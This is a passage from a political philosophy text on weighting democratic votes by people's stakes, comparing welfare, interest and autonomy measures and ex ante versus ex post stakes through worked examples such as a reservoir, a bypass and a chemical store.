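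Pattanaik and Xu call this principle naive and see the result as a reason to give up one of the assumptions. According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, they doubt the third assumption. Someone who can take a train or a red car has more choice than someone who can take a blue car or a red car, although each has two options. Adding the red car increases choice more when the other option is a train than when it is a blue car.

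Van Hees proves that one natural repair leads to contradictions. On this repair, a new option adds more freedom the more it differs from the most similar option already in the set. Suppose someone can go to Greece for one, two, three or four weeks, and that the sets {1} and {4} offer equal freedom. If we add a three-week holiday to both, it is two weeks away from 1 but only one week away from 4, so {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}. If we then add a two-week holiday, it is one week away from the nearest option in each set, so {1, 2, 3} still offers more than {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday before the three-week one, the same reasoning shows that {2, 3, 4} offers more than {1, 2, 3}. Comparing each new option with the least similar one in the set also leads to a contradiction.

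Counting also ignores how good the options are. If one person can have only a good apple and another only a rotten one, they count as equally free. Sen thinks a measure of freedom has to consider people's preferences, but that would make it partly a measure of welfare. Extra options can also make people less autonomous by tempting them away from the lives they want to lead. Raz thinks immoral options don't matter to the value of autonomy, but Wall argues that some people need access to them. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* (2025) also finds Raz's claim too strong.

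Most people seem to judge freedom by how many options they have. In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare sets of options for choosing a hospital. A large majority judged which set offered more freedom by its size, but when they judged which set was better overall, they more often looked at the quality of the options. More than 80 per cent chose a set with more freedom at least once even though they didn't think its best option was any better. This suggests citizens would accept that losing options is a real loss, but not that the number of options measures how much they have lost. For voting weights, a rough judgement that a decision would leave people with hardly any decent options may be enough.

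### Weighting people by their subjection to law

Another approach measures how much the law controls a person's life. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, thinks that being subject to a state's laws entitles people to vote there, while being affected entitles them only to a justification. That seems to give tourists a vote. Owen would solve this by weighting votes according to the scope, degree and duration of each person's subjection, so a tourist like Donald would get a tiny fraction of a vote in Mexico.

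Angell replies that weighting votes by scope and degree would favour people who want to commit crimes. The law constrains people by forbidding things they want to do, so it constrains a burglar more than a neighbour who has never wanted to steal, and the burglar would get more votes. Weighting by duration has odd results too. Women live longer than men on average, so they would be subject to the law for longer and get more votes.

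Owen could avoid the problem with burglars by ignoring what people want, since the law against burglary binds both neighbours equally. But a ban on a religion also binds believers and non-believers equally, and treating them alike would overlook the people whose lives the ban would ruin. The burglar problem arises for any measure that depends on what people want to do with their lives, including a weighted version of Angell's own principle. Burglary could be a career burglar's central plan, and Angell says that what generally matters is how people choose their plans, not what the plans are. Angell could exclude burglary with the moral filter that he and Huseby apply to offensive interests, but Owen could use the same filter.

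Measuring stakes by subjection to law also leaves out private power. Fung points out that employers can threaten people's freedom as much as governments do. Closing a town's only factory may upset more plans than most new laws would.

### Ambitious and modest plans

Suppose a town is voting on whether to build over its running track. Yusuf is training for the Olympics and would have to give up without the track. Vera jogs there but could easily use the park. Running has a centrality of 9 for Yusuf, and he can't replace any of it, so his stake is 9. It has a centrality of 3 for Vera, and she can replace nine-tenths of it, so her stake is 0.3. If votes were weighted by stake, it would take 31 people with Vera's stake to outvote Yusuf.

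Yusuf's ambition gives him extra votes, much as Felix's trained ear did in the choice between a quartet and a band. We might discount Felix's welfare stake because he chose to train his ear. But an autonomy measure counts Yusuf's plan because he chose it, so it can't easily discount ambitious plans, however much they require from other people.

People with many plans also get larger stakes if we add the plans up. To prevent this, officials could give everyone 10 centrality points to divide among their plans. If Tomas has only two plans, to look after his garden and to see his grandchildren, the garden might get 5 points. A businesswoman with ten equally central projects would have 1 point for each. This protects people with modest plans and limits the influence of the superrich traveller. But it rewards people who care about only one thing. The businesswoman could have had a stake of 10 in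 a single project if she had neglected everything else.

### Plans shaped by deprivation

Hana lives under the law that restricts married women's work and has no plan to get a job. Repeal wouldn't help her carry out any current plan, but the law severely limits her options, so an autonomy measure can still give her a large stake in repealing it. Officials wouldn't have to claim that a job would be good for her or that she secretly wants one. Wall's argument supports this, because he thinks people whose lives happen to suit them still lack something if they could not have chosen otherwise.

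The case is harder if Hana married freely, knowing what the law would do. Wall distinguishes between autonomously choosing a life and living autonomously, which requires continuing to make one's own decisions. He discusses John Stuart Mill's view of women who freely entered polygamous marriages that Mill regarded as a form of slavery. If autonomy means living autonomously, as Wall assumes, Hana's stake in repeal is large however she came to be married. If choosing her life autonomously is enough, the law may have taken little from her that she didn't agree to give up.

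Angell's requirement that people choose their plans autonomously can also work against people like Hana. Suppose the council wants to build a road through the street where she has brought up her children and looks after her neighbours. She would lose nearly everything she lives for. But she chose her plans without an adequate range of options, so on a strict reading they don't count, while a richer neighbour's plan to restore his house counts in full. This would punish her for having had few options. It seems better to count the plans people actually have and treat a lack of options as a separate loss. Angell and Huseby would probably also give Hana's interests extra weight, since their priority for people with little autonomy works much like the concave welfare formula.

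### People made better off against their will

Walter is 70, has bad lungs and lives on one of the houseboats that the council wants to clear. Moving to a flat might gain him 6 points on a list of interests, because his health would improve. On the autonomy measure he might lose 9, because the river is the centre of his life and nothing could replace it. The move is therefore a gain on one measure and a loss on the other, but we can't subtract one number from the other because they are on different scales.

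If officials based Walter's voting weight on the gain to his health, he would use the votes to oppose the move. An autonomy measure avoids this mismatch, because the plan that gives him a large stake is also his reason for voting against the flats. But people can agree on every fact about Walter's life and still disagree about how much he has at stake overall. If autonomy is only one component of well-being, better health could make up for much of his loss, and might even outweigh it. If others must respect his autonomy regardless of how it affects his welfare, the benefits of the flat don't reduce that loss.

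A decision can both increase and reduce a person's autonomy. Suppose a town is voting on whether to ban slot machines. Simon plays them every evening and wants to keep them, but before he started he was saving to open a bakery. A ban would take away what he now organises his life around, but it might also allow him to return to his old plan. Wall thinks people have an interest in resisting temptations that lead them away from their plans, but also in being open to new ways of living, so we can't assume that the bakery is what Simon really wants. As with Leila's health and livelihood, if the gain and the loss cancel out, he has no stake. If officials add the sizes of the two effects instead, he gets a large say, which he will probably use to keep the machines.

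## One decision scored by all three measures

Suppose a county is voting on whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. To keep the arithmetic short, only four people vote, and they all know what the reservoir would do. The scores are illustrative and give the size of each person's stake from 0 to 10.

| | Farmer | Tenant | Investor | Angler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | against | for | for | against |
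| Welfare | 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Interests | 4 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 9 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The farmer would have to leave land she has worked all her life. She would be about as happy in town, so she scores 1 for welfare. She would lose her home and livelihood, but compensation and a new job would make up for much of that, so she scores 4 for interests. She scores 9 for autonomy because she has organised her life around farming this land, and nothing in town could replace it.

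The tap water in the tenant's flat often makes people ill. Safe water would protect his health and make his home fit to live in, so he scores 9 for interests. His welfare score is 4 because he has largely got used to boiling water and being ill now and then. He scores 3 for autonomy, since illness interrupts his plans but rarely makes him give one up.

The investor owns shares in the company that would build the dam. She would enjoy the profit a little, so she scores 2 for welfare. She is already rich, so more money would do little for her interests, and she scores 1 on that measure. She scores 0 for autonomy because none of her plans depends on the reservoir and she could invest in something else.

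The angler fishes in the valley every weekend and would be miserable if he couldn't, so he scores 6 for welfare. He scores 1 for interests because he would keep his health, home and job. He scores 2 for autonomy because he hasn't built the rest of his life around fishing. If he had, he would be more like the vintage-car owners to whom Angell would give a say on British traffic rules, and his autonomy score should be higher.

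### From scores to votes

As in the quarry example, each person's share of the votes equals their share of the total stake. The farmer therefore gets 1/13 of the votes when stakes are measured by welfare, 4/15 when measured by interests and 9/14 when measured by autonomy. The table shows everyone's share as a rounded percentage.

| Measure | Farmer | Tenant | Investor | Angler | Total against | Result |
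|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 8 | 31 | 15 | 46 | 53.8 | no reservoir, 7 to 6 |
| Interests | 27 | 60 | 7 | 7 | 33.3 | reservoir, 10 to 5 |
| Autonomy | 64 | 21 | 0 | 14 | 78.6 | no reservoir, 11 to 3 |

A small scoring error could change the welfare result. If the angler's misery were 5 instead of 6, the vote would be a tie. The other two results would hold even with much larger errors. The tenant's interest score could fall from 9 to 5, or the farmer's autonomy score from 9 to 2, without changing the winner.

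The measures disagree even when everyone accepts all the scores, so better evidence about the four people wouldn't settle which measure to use. A vote among the four wouldn't settle it either. The farmer and the angler win on welfare and autonomy, and the tenant and the investor win on interests, so they would probably split two against two, just as they would if each had one vote on the reservoir.

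### Choosing the measure by the reason for a say

The county could instead ask why people should have a say, and choose the measure that fits the answer. A welfare measure fits if the aim is to produce the most welfare, an interest measure if it is to let people protect things like their health and homes, and an autonomy measure if it is to give them control over their own lives. A measure that doesn't fit the aim would give the extra votes to the wrong people. If the county wanted people to control their own lives but weighted votes by welfare, it would give the angler six times as many votes as the farmer, even though the reservoir would change the farmer's life far more.

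Bengtson (2021), in *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry*, uses the same method to decide whether people who stand to gain from a decision have a claim to a say, or only people who stand to lose. He quotes Ben Saunders, who finds it "far from obvious" that we need to enfranchise people before doing something that benefits them. If only losses counted, the tenant and the investor would have no votes, and the farmer and the angler would win on every measure. Bengtson thinks we must look at the two main reasons behind the all-affected principle, which he identifies as self-government and the opportunity to protect one's interests. He argues that both support counting gains as well as losses. This seems right for the tenant, who needs a vote to protect his health even though the reservoir would only improve his water.

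But a reason for giving people a vote may not be a reason for giving them more votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey derive the proportionality principle from the more basic principle that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. They add that respect and autonomy require people to represent themselves whenever possible. On this view, autonomy explains why the farmer should cast her votes herself instead of leaving them to a trustee, but it doesn't follow that her number of votes should depend on her autonomy score. Someone who wants to use the autonomy measure has to show that autonomy also matters to how many votes she should get.

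The autonomy measure also leaves the investor without a vote. Angell and Huseby suggest she might still have a stake, because many people care about taking part in their state's decisions, and this can be one of the projects they organise their lives around. If the investor is like this, excluding her would affect her autonomy even though the reservoir itself wouldn't. But the same would be true of every decision the county made, so this is a better argument for giving her some minimum vote than for raising her stake in the reservoir.

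The right reason might also vary from one decision to another. Valentini doubts that any general principle can determine who should decide. She thinks it depends on the values behind each practice and on what is feasible. When a university hires a lecturer, for example, the aim is good teaching and research, and a small committee may serve that aim better than a vote of the whole department. One could extend her approach to the choice of measure. A public water board exists to supply safe water, which suggests measuring interests, while a hearing on whether the state may take someone's land suggests measuring autonomy. The reservoir decision involves both supplying water and taking land, so this approach would not suggest a single measure for it.

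*Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021) goes further and argues that none of the usual reasons explains why being affected by a decision entitles someone to a say. It rejects interest protection, self-government and welfare, which correspond closely to the three measures, as well as two alternatives, equal relations and fairness. Anyone persuaded by this should doubt whether votes ought to follow stakes at all, which is a bigger problem than not knowing how to measure stakes.

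If at least one of the reasons is sound, starting from it still seems the best approach, because the county can then explain the result to the people who lose. It could tell the tenant that the vote was meant to protect people's control over their lives, and that the farmer had more of that control at stake. The tenant might reject this reason, but he would know what it was. The approach gives no clear answer if the county accepts several reasons, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey do.

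### Combining the measures

A county that accepts all three reasons might average the three sets of vote shares. About 55 per cent of the votes would then be against the reservoir, so the proposal would fail. But if the county counted the interest shares twice because it thought health and housing especially important, only about 49.8 per cent would be against, and the reservoir would go ahead.

| Combination | Farmer | Tenant | Investor | Angler | Total against |
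|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33 | 37 | 7 | 22 | 55.3 |
| Interests counted twice | 31 | 43 | 7 | 18 | 49.8 |

The weights given to the measures therefore determine the result, and it is hard to see how officials could defend one set over the other. Equal weights are no more neutral than any others, and they risk counting the same thing twice. Christiano, for example, treats generic interests as a public version of well-being, so someone who agrees with him has no obvious reason to include both measures.

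Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, suggests that the weights might come from an index made specifically for deciding who should have a say. It would be based on our considered judgements about which effects matter and how much influence they should give people. He doubts that an index of welfare would do, because someone may be so disgusted by what a neighbour reads that their well-being is seriously at stake, but they still shouldn't have any power over the neighbour's reading. He thinks the right index might be a complicated combination that includes effects on well-being and on people's legal position.

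Judgements about cases can rule out some weights. If we are confident that the farmer should have more say than the angler, we can't rely on welfare alone. But both combinations in the table put the four people in the same order: tenant, farmer, angler, investor. To choose between them, we would need to judge how much more say the tenant should have than the farmer. Few people have intuitions precise enough for this, since a difference of a few percentage points would be enough to change the outcome.

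People who think only one of the measures is correct, but don't know which, could combine them by weighting each by how confident they are in it. The reservoir would go ahead if they were more than about 49 per cent confident in the interest measure and divided the rest of their confidence equally between welfare and autonomy. This at least gives the weights a meaning, but officials will differ in their confidence, and a county would still have to decide whose to use.

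Another drawback of averaging shares is that every measure has the same influence on the result, even when hardly anything is at stake on it. Suppose a decision would affect nobody's autonomy except the angler's, and his only by 0.1. He would have all the autonomy votes, and so at least a third of the combined total. Adding the original scores avoids this. With that method, the reservoir loses by 23 to 19, or wins by 29 to 28 if interests count twice. But adding scores requires us to assume that a point of welfare is worth the same as a point of autonomy, which we can't establish from the scores.

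Under Tanasoca's alternative, citizens weigh everyone's claims themselves before voting, so officials wouldn't need to choose any weights. Each voter could use whichever measure they found most convincing. In a large county, the result might depend on which measure had the most supporters. With only four voters, all directly affected, it would depend on whether any of them would vote against their own side.

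### Priority and the largest stake

The county could rank the measures instead of weighting them. If autonomy came first, interests would matter only when the autonomy vote was tied, and welfare would matter only when the votes on both autonomy and interests were tied. Ranking avoids comparing points on different scales, but exact ties would be so rare that the county would almost always decide by autonomy alone. The county would build the reservoir if it ranked interests first, but not if it ranked autonomy or welfare first.

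With a threshold, the lower measures could decide some cases. The county might use autonomy whenever someone's autonomy score is at least 5, and interests otherwise. The farmer scores 9, so she and the angler would win. If she scored 4.9, the county would switch to interests and she would lose 10 to 5, even though she and the angler would still have more than twice as much autonomy at stake as the other side. The same kind of sharp jump occurs when a city ignores stakes below a threshold.

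The remaining option is to give each person the benefit of the doubt by using whichever measure makes their stake largest. The farmer would score 9 on autonomy, the tenant 9 on interests, the investor 2 on welfare and the angler 6 on welfare, so the reservoir would lose by 15 to 11. This method is attractive if the main worry is overlooking something that matters a great deal to someone. But if officials had scored interests from 0 to 20 instead, doubling every interest score, the tenant would have 18 and the reservoir would win by 20 to 15.

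Using each person's largest share of the votes would fix the problem of scales. The shares are about 64 for the farmer, 60 for the tenant, 15 for the investor and 46 for the angler, so the reservoir loses by 110 to 75. But this rule would give people a reason to lobby for new measures. If the investor persuaded the county to add a measure of money on which she had 90 per cent of the total stake, her largest share would rise from 15 to 90, nobody else's would change, and the reservoir would win by 150 to 110. The rule is meant to protect people whom other measures overlook, but in this case it would help the investor, who has the least to lose.

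### When the measures agree

The choice of measure doesn't matter if the same side has the larger total stake on all three. This is probably common when one group has far more at stake than everyone else. Flanigan and colleagues, who think people's stakes may be measurable only to the nearest order of magnitude, mention wheelchair ramps as an example. Someone who can't enter a public building without a ramp probably has a large stake in the ramp on any of the three measures, while most other people have very little.

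We can sometimes tell that two measures will agree without adding up both. Suppose a wheelchair user who wants a ramp scores 8 for welfare and 4 for interests, and ten taxpayers who oppose it each score 0.1 for welfare and 0.2 for interests. Switching from welfare to interests halves the wheelchair user's stake and doubles the taxpayers', so it can reduce the wheelchair user's lead by a factor of four at most. The lead on welfare is 8 to 1, so the ramp must also win on interests, and it does, by 4 to 2. In the valley, the same switch multiplies the farmer's stake by 4 and divides the angler's by 6, a relative change of 24, so a lead of 7 to 6 on welfare is far too small to guarantee that the two measures agree.

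The number of people on each side also matters. A real reservoir would supply many tenants. With two tenants like the one in the example, the reservoir would win on welfare by 10 to 7. With four, it would also win on autonomy, by 12 to 11, and so would win on all three measures.

With a thousand tenants, the farmer would lose overwhelmingly even on the measure that gives her the largest stake. Extra votes wouldn't protect her, just as they couldn't protect Leila from the quarry. She would need a right of the kind Stilz defends, or a veto, which Arrhenius counts as a form of influence over a decision. But the county would then have to decide whether her claim to the land is strong enough to justify leaving a thousand people without safe water.

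## Stakes before and after the outcome is known

The four voters in the valley all knew what the reservoir would do. Voters rarely know this much, and officials who weight votes by stakes have to set the weights before the outcome is known. An ex ante stake is assessed at that point, from what may happen and how likely it is, while an ex post stake is assessed afterwards, from what did happen.

Suppose a council is voting on whether a firm may store explosive chemicals next to Tara's house for a year. The chemicals have a 1 in 100 chance of exploding, in which case she would lose 100 points on whichever measure the council uses. If we multiply the loss by its probability, her ex ante stake is 1. Her ex post stake is 100 if the chemicals explode. If they don't, it is 0, unless living with the risk was itself a loss.

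Even ex post stakes are partly guesswork, because they compare what happened with what would have happened under the other option, which nobody sees. If a café closes a year after a new road opens, the road may have caused the closure, or the café may have been about to close anyway.

### Actually, probably and possibly affected

Angell and Huseby ask whether the all-affected principle should cover the people a decision actually, probably or possibly affects, and they leave the question open. Before the vote, the chemicals could affect Tara but probably won't. Whether they actually do depends on what happens during the year.

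Goodin objects to using actual effects because we learn them too late, and because doing so is circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. The political theorist David Miller raises a similar objection with a choice between two policies, one that harms a group of outsiders and one that doesn't affect them. Arrhenius assigns numbers to Miller's case, which we can apply to a town upwind of a more populous village, choosing between an incinerator and a recycling plant. The villagers are currently at 0.

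| | Each town resident | Each villager |
|---|---|---|
| Incinerator | 10 | −10 |
| Recycling plant | 5 | 0 |

If only the town votes, it builds the incinerator and harms the villagers, who had no say. If the villagers vote too, they outvote the town and get the recycling plant, so they have voted on a decision that turned out not to affect them. So neither group of voters matches the group its decision affects.

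Arrhenius replies that the villagers are affected because the two options would leave them at different levels. Each villager has 10 points at stake and each town resident has 5, whichever option wins. We can work this out from the options alone, so the reasoning is not circular. Owen makes essentially the same reply to Goodin in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*.

Fung keeps closer to actual effects. He takes Goodin to complain that the right electorate depends on the decision and that different electorates would make different decisions, but he doesn't think either point makes the principle incoherent. Suppose two neighbouring towns never affect each other. If the border moved by a few blocks, each town might make slightly different decisions but still not affect the other. Both borders would then satisfy the principle, and Fung sees nothing wrong with having two acceptable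 answers. That seems right, but neither electorate is acceptable in the incinerator case, so Fung would need his further suggestion that electorates should change as effects appear.

Frederick Whelan, who wrote an early paper on who should belong to a democratic electorate, worried about an infinite regress. He thought people would first have to vote on whom a decision affects, which would require an earlier vote on who could take part in that one, and so on. Arrhenius answers that nobody needs to settle this by voting. Whom a decision affects depends on which effects matter and what the options would do, and we can look for evidence about both.

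The other regress starts from a voter whose vote decides the result. Suppose Adam, Bea and Carl each have 1 point at stake in a choice between two options, and Bea and Carl favour opposite sides. Adam's vote will decide the result, so Bea and Carl have a stake in how he votes. Perhaps all three should first vote on how Adam should vote, and before that on how to vote in that vote, and so on. But as Arrhenius points out, each extra vote would be a choice between the same two outcomes, with the same stakes for the same people, so it would just repeat the original vote.

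Goodin's own solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision could affect. Angell thinks the word "possible" makes this so extreme. Counting only central life plans wouldn't help much, because almost any decision could affect almost anyone's plans through a long enough chain of causes. *How to diagnose democratic deficits in global politics* (2017) notes that the most logically consistent reading of the all-affected principle seems so demanding that it may not be useful for judging real institutions.

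Goodin's later work gives more weight to how likely the effects are. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he argues that voting with one's neighbours used to make sense because people who live close together tend to affect each other more often, more deeply, in more ways and with more certainty. He thinks these four features are what matter, and that our relations with many people far away now have them too. He doesn't say how to weigh certainty against depth, but he mentions that a single unlikely encounter with an oncologist can matter more to someone than all their dealings with the neighbours.

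### Which probabilities should count

Arrhenius suggests that if we count possible effects, we should adjust people's influence to match the probability that their interests are at stake. But we may be uncertain both about which option will win and about what an option would do if it won. An ex ante stake should reflect only uncertainty about what the options would do. If the town also discounted the villagers' stakes by the probability that the incinerator would win, it would have to estimate how the vote would go, which depends on how many votes the villagers get, so the method would again be circular.

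Arrhenius expects that, with probabilities included, most people would have almost no influence over most decisions. Each person's influence would be tiny, but together they could still decide the outcome. Suppose a village is voting on whether to open a laboratory that has a one in a billion chance of starting a pandemic that kills everyone, and a person who dies loses 100 points. Each person's stake in avoiding the pandemic is only 0.0000001 points, but eight billion people together have 800 points at stake. If the 100 villagers would each gain 5 points from the laboratory, the rest of the world outvotes them by 800 to 500.

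That may be the right result if the estimate is accurate. But if the true chance is one in ten billion, the world has only 80 points at stake and the villagers win. Officials have no reliable way to tell such small probabilities apart. They could ignore outcomes below some probability, as Hultin Rosenberg's limit to foreseeable consequences might do, but that would leave out some remote disasters altogether.

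### Two authors' terms

Angell has taken two positions that sound different. The earlier life plan principle depends on whom a decision will "actually" affect, which we may not know for sure until afterwards. In *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, a paper on the all-affected principle, Angell says that the choice situation determines people's stakes before the outcome, and that the option the group chooses is irrelevant.

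We can mostly reconcile these positions if "actually affected" means that the options really would make a difference to someone. We may then learn more about an option's effects by waiting, but nobody's stake changes because that option won. Neither position settles Tara's case, however. The later definition gives people a stake if at least one option "will" promote or frustrate their interests, and the chemicals only might affect hers. Adding probabilities would give her a small stake. It would also achieve much of what Angell wanted from the word "actually", since people with only a remote chance of being affected would have hardly any say.

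Christiano's *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* uses "ex ante" differently. There, a person's ex ante stake in an exchange is how far the exchange could advance their legitimate interests, leaving aside how resources are distributed. Their "actual" stake takes that distribution into account. Suppose two farmers are negotiating with the only mill in the district. One has savings, and the other will lose her farm if she can't sell this year's grain. If they are otherwise alike, they have equal ex ante stakes in Christiano's sense, but the farmer without savings has a larger actual stake. We can assess both kinds of stake before anyone makes a deal, so both are ex ante in the sense used here.

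Christiano needs to distinguish ex ante stakes from actual stakes because he uses stakes to criticise the distribution of resources. He thinks people in a society have roughly equal ex ante stakes in its whole system of exchange, that they should therefore have equal capacities to make agreements, and that society should provide the education and resources this requires. Actual stakes couldn't support this criticism, because they already depend on how resources are distributed.

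### Net and gross expected stakes

Multiplying a loss by its probability works for Tara because she can only lose. The right method is less clear when an option could make someone either much better or much worse off. Suppose a town is voting on a bypass. Ines runs a café on the main road, and with less traffic, the street might become a pleasant place to sit, or she might lose her customers. Hugo would certainly get to work a little faster.

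| | Ines | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the bypass | +10 or −10, equally likely | +1 |
| Net expected stake | 0 | 1 |
| Gross expected stake | 10 | 1 |

Let d be the difference the bypass would make to someone in one possible future, and p the probability of that future. The two formulas differ only in when they drop the minus signs:

net expected stake = |sum of (p × d)|

gross expected stake = sum of (p × |d|)

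For Ines, the net stake is |0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10| = 0, and the gross stake is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10. So Hugo has more at stake than Ines on the net measure, but only a tenth as much on the gross measure. The gross stake is never smaller than the net stake, and the two are equal if the option can't both help and harm the same person.

Someone who wants weighted votes to produce the most welfare should use net stakes. The theorem about weighted voting still holds with expected welfare in place of welfare, because the option backed by the larger total net stake has the larger expected total welfare. Gross stakes can produce the wrong result. If nine people like Hugo vote for the bypass and Ines votes against it, she wins 10 to 9. The town then gives up 9 points of certain benefit, although the bypass was as likely to help Ines as to harm her.

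But Ines does seem to have something at stake. The bypass will change her life far more than Hugo's, whether she gains or loses from it. She may also have a strong view about it, because many people would refuse to risk their livelihood even if they were as likely to gain as to lose. If we think people should decide for themselves which large risks to take, gross stakes are the better measure.

A person's gross stake is also the expected value of their ex post stake. Ines will gain 10 or lose 10 if the town builds the bypass, so her ex post stake will be 10 either way. Suppose the town learns from a survey before the vote that her customers would stay. Her net stake rises from 0 to 10, while her gross stake stays at 10. On average, better information leaves gross stakes unchanged, and it can raise net stakes but never lowers them. A town that uses net stakes and votes before doing any research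 may therefore give too little weight to the people it knows least about.

Gross stakes have a problem when both options are risky. Suppose the council has to choose between two lottery machines to fill the last place at a school. Each machine gives Ines's daughter a 1 in 2 chance of the place, which is worth 10 points to her. The machines work independently, so there is a 1 in 2 chance that only one of them would give her the place. Her gross stake in the choice of machine is therefore 5, although she has no reason to care which machine the council uses. Officials could avoid this by comparing the best result under one option with the best under the other, and the worst with the worst. The daughter's stake would then be 0, while Ines's stake in the bypass would still be 10.

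### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose the firm removes the chemicals after a year and nothing has exploded. Tara never knew about them, so she didn't worry, and the risk didn't affect the price of her house. Philosophers of law disagree about whether she was any worse off.

Claire Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that exposing someone to a risk harms them even if the feared result never happens. She also thinks that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit. This fits how people treat lottery tickets, which are worth money before the draw. But a losing ticket is worth nothing afterwards, and one could likewise say that Tara's risk counts for nothing once the year has ended without the feared result.

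Stephen Perry (1995) argues in *Risk, Harm, and Responsibility* that risk isn't a harm in itself. To say that Tara faced a 1 in 100 risk may only mean that about one in every hundred stores like this one explodes. Perhaps this store was never going to explode, because its valves were sound and nobody would drop a match. If so, the number describes a group of stores, or our ignorance about this one, and it is hard to see what Tara lost.

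John Oberdiek offers another explanation in *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009) and later work. He thinks that imposing a risk on people takes away safe options and so reduces their autonomy. If someone hides traps in a field, a walker has fewer safe ways across, even if by luck she crosses unharmed. Similarly, Tara could no longer sit safely in her garden, even though she sat there every day and came to no harm.

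Perry's point about the valves also raises a difficulty for Oberdiek. The traps would have injured anyone who stepped on them, but if the chemicals were never going to explode, the garden was safe all along. Oberdiek's view is more convincing if an option counts as safe only when there is good evidence that it is. People have to base their plans on evidence, and if Tara had known about the chemicals, she would have had good reason to move her children's bedroom to the other side of the house.

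All three could agree that Tara had a stake before the vote, since the chemicals might have killed her. They disagree only about what to count afterwards. The answer also depends on what a stake consists of:

- On a welfare measure, Perry is right if well-being consists of good experiences, because the risk changed nothing that Tara experienced. If it consists of satisfied preferences, Finkelstein has a better case, since Tara surely wanted not to live next to explosives.
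- On an interest measure, it depends on the list. Tara's health was unaffected, but Warren's examples of essential goods include security, which she did lose for a year.
- On an autonomy measure, Oberdiek's answer fits best, but only for risks large enough to matter. Every passing car makes the pavement slightly less safe, and if Raz is right that autonomy requires only an adequate range of options, most such risks take away nothing that people need.

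Officials who treat risk as a loss in itself must also avoid counting it twice. Tara's ex ante stake of 1 already reflects the chance of an explosion. If they added another point for being exposed to it, her stake would double without any change in what might happen to her. The extra point would make sense only if it measured something else, such as the use of her garden.

### One certain victim or many people at risk

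When a decision puts many people at risk, we may be able to predict how many it will harm without knowing which ones. Suppose a county can pay for an operation that Clara needs to survive, or replace a water pipe that will otherwise kill exactly two of the 1,000 people who drink from it, but can't afford both. Nobody can tell which two, so each has a 1 in 500 chance of dying. People score 100 if they live and 1 if they die.

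| | Clara | Each water user | All water users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante stake | 99 | 0.198 | 198 |
| Ex post stake | 99 | 99 for two people, 0 for the others | 198 |

If the county weights votes by stakes, the pipe wins by 198 to 99, and it would win by the same margin if everyone knew the two names. So if only the totals matter, the county doesn't have to choose between ex ante and ex post stakes.

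The county does have to choose if it uses a threshold. If it ignored stakes below 1, no water user would have a vote and Clara would win. But if it knew which two people were in danger, each of them would have as many votes as Clara, and together they would outvote her.

The choice also matters if the county gives priority to people who are worse off. The sharply curved function f(I) = −1/I gives Clara a weight of 0.99. If the county applies the function to each person's expected welfare, the water users all count as well off, because even without the new pipe they can expect about 99.8 out of 100. Their weights add up to only 0.02, and Clara wins. If the county instead applies the function to each way a person's life may turn out and then averages the results, the water users' weights add up to 1.98 and the pipe wins, because this method takes into account that two of them will end up as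 badly off as Clara would.

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a reply to Harsanyi, the economist Peter Diamond gave a well-known reason to care about people's prospects as well as outcomes. He compares giving a benefit to one of two people outright with tossing a coin for it. The total is the same because one person gets the benefit either way, but Diamond prefers the coin toss because it gives both people a chance. Clara could make a similar argument, since each water user has a 499 in 500 chance of surviving without the new pipe, while she has no chance without the operation.

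In *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010), Fleurbaey argues for judging risky policies by how people will end up. The county knows that two water users will die if it doesn't replace the pipe. The figure of 1 in 500 reflects only that it doesn't know who they are. Those two people have as much to lose as Clara, and it seems wrong to protect them less because the county can't name them.

Johann Frick (2015) argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* that prospects matter. Contractualists think a policy must be justifiable to each person it affects. Frick imagines a disease that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would fully protect 999,000 of them but let 1,000 identified children die. A third would give every child a 99.9 per cent chance of full protection and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying.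 The second and third vaccines would lead to about the same number of deaths, but Frick thinks only the third can be justified to every child, since it gives each of them the best prospects.

Votes weighted by net expected stakes can't reflect this difference. Suppose a child loses 1 point from a paralysed leg and 100 from death. Compared with the vaccine that paralyses, the vaccine that abandons 1,000 identified children has 999,000 points in its favour and 99,000 against, a lead of 900,000. The vaccine that spreads the risk would give each child an expected gain of 0.9 points, which also adds up to 900,000. Frick's view would give the 1,000 identified children a claim that other people's small gains can't simply outweigh. As with Leila and the quarry, such a claim looks more like a right than a larger number of votes.

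But comparing people one by one favours Clara over the water users, because her ex ante stake is 500 times as large as any of theirs. The county would then have to explain to the families of two dead water users why it gave the victims less protection than Clara.

For voting weights, the simplest way to protect the water users is to have no threshold, or to apply it to the size of the possible loss before multiplying that loss by its probability. Each water user could lose 99 points, so all would keep their small votes. The drawback is that everyone on Earth would also pass this test in the vote on the laboratory.

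### What ex post stakes can still do

Ex post stakes are known too late to set the weights for the same vote, but officials can use them to decide whom to compensate. If Ines's café fails because of the bypass, the town can pay her for what she lost. Promising this in advance also changes her ex ante stake. If the town guarantees to cover the whole loss, she will either gain 10 or end up where she started. Her gross stake falls from 10 to 5 and her net stake rises from 0 to 5, so she now has a clear reason to vote for the bypass. Compensation works only for losses that money can make up for, and the farmer in the valley could get the full price of her land and still lose the life she had built on it.

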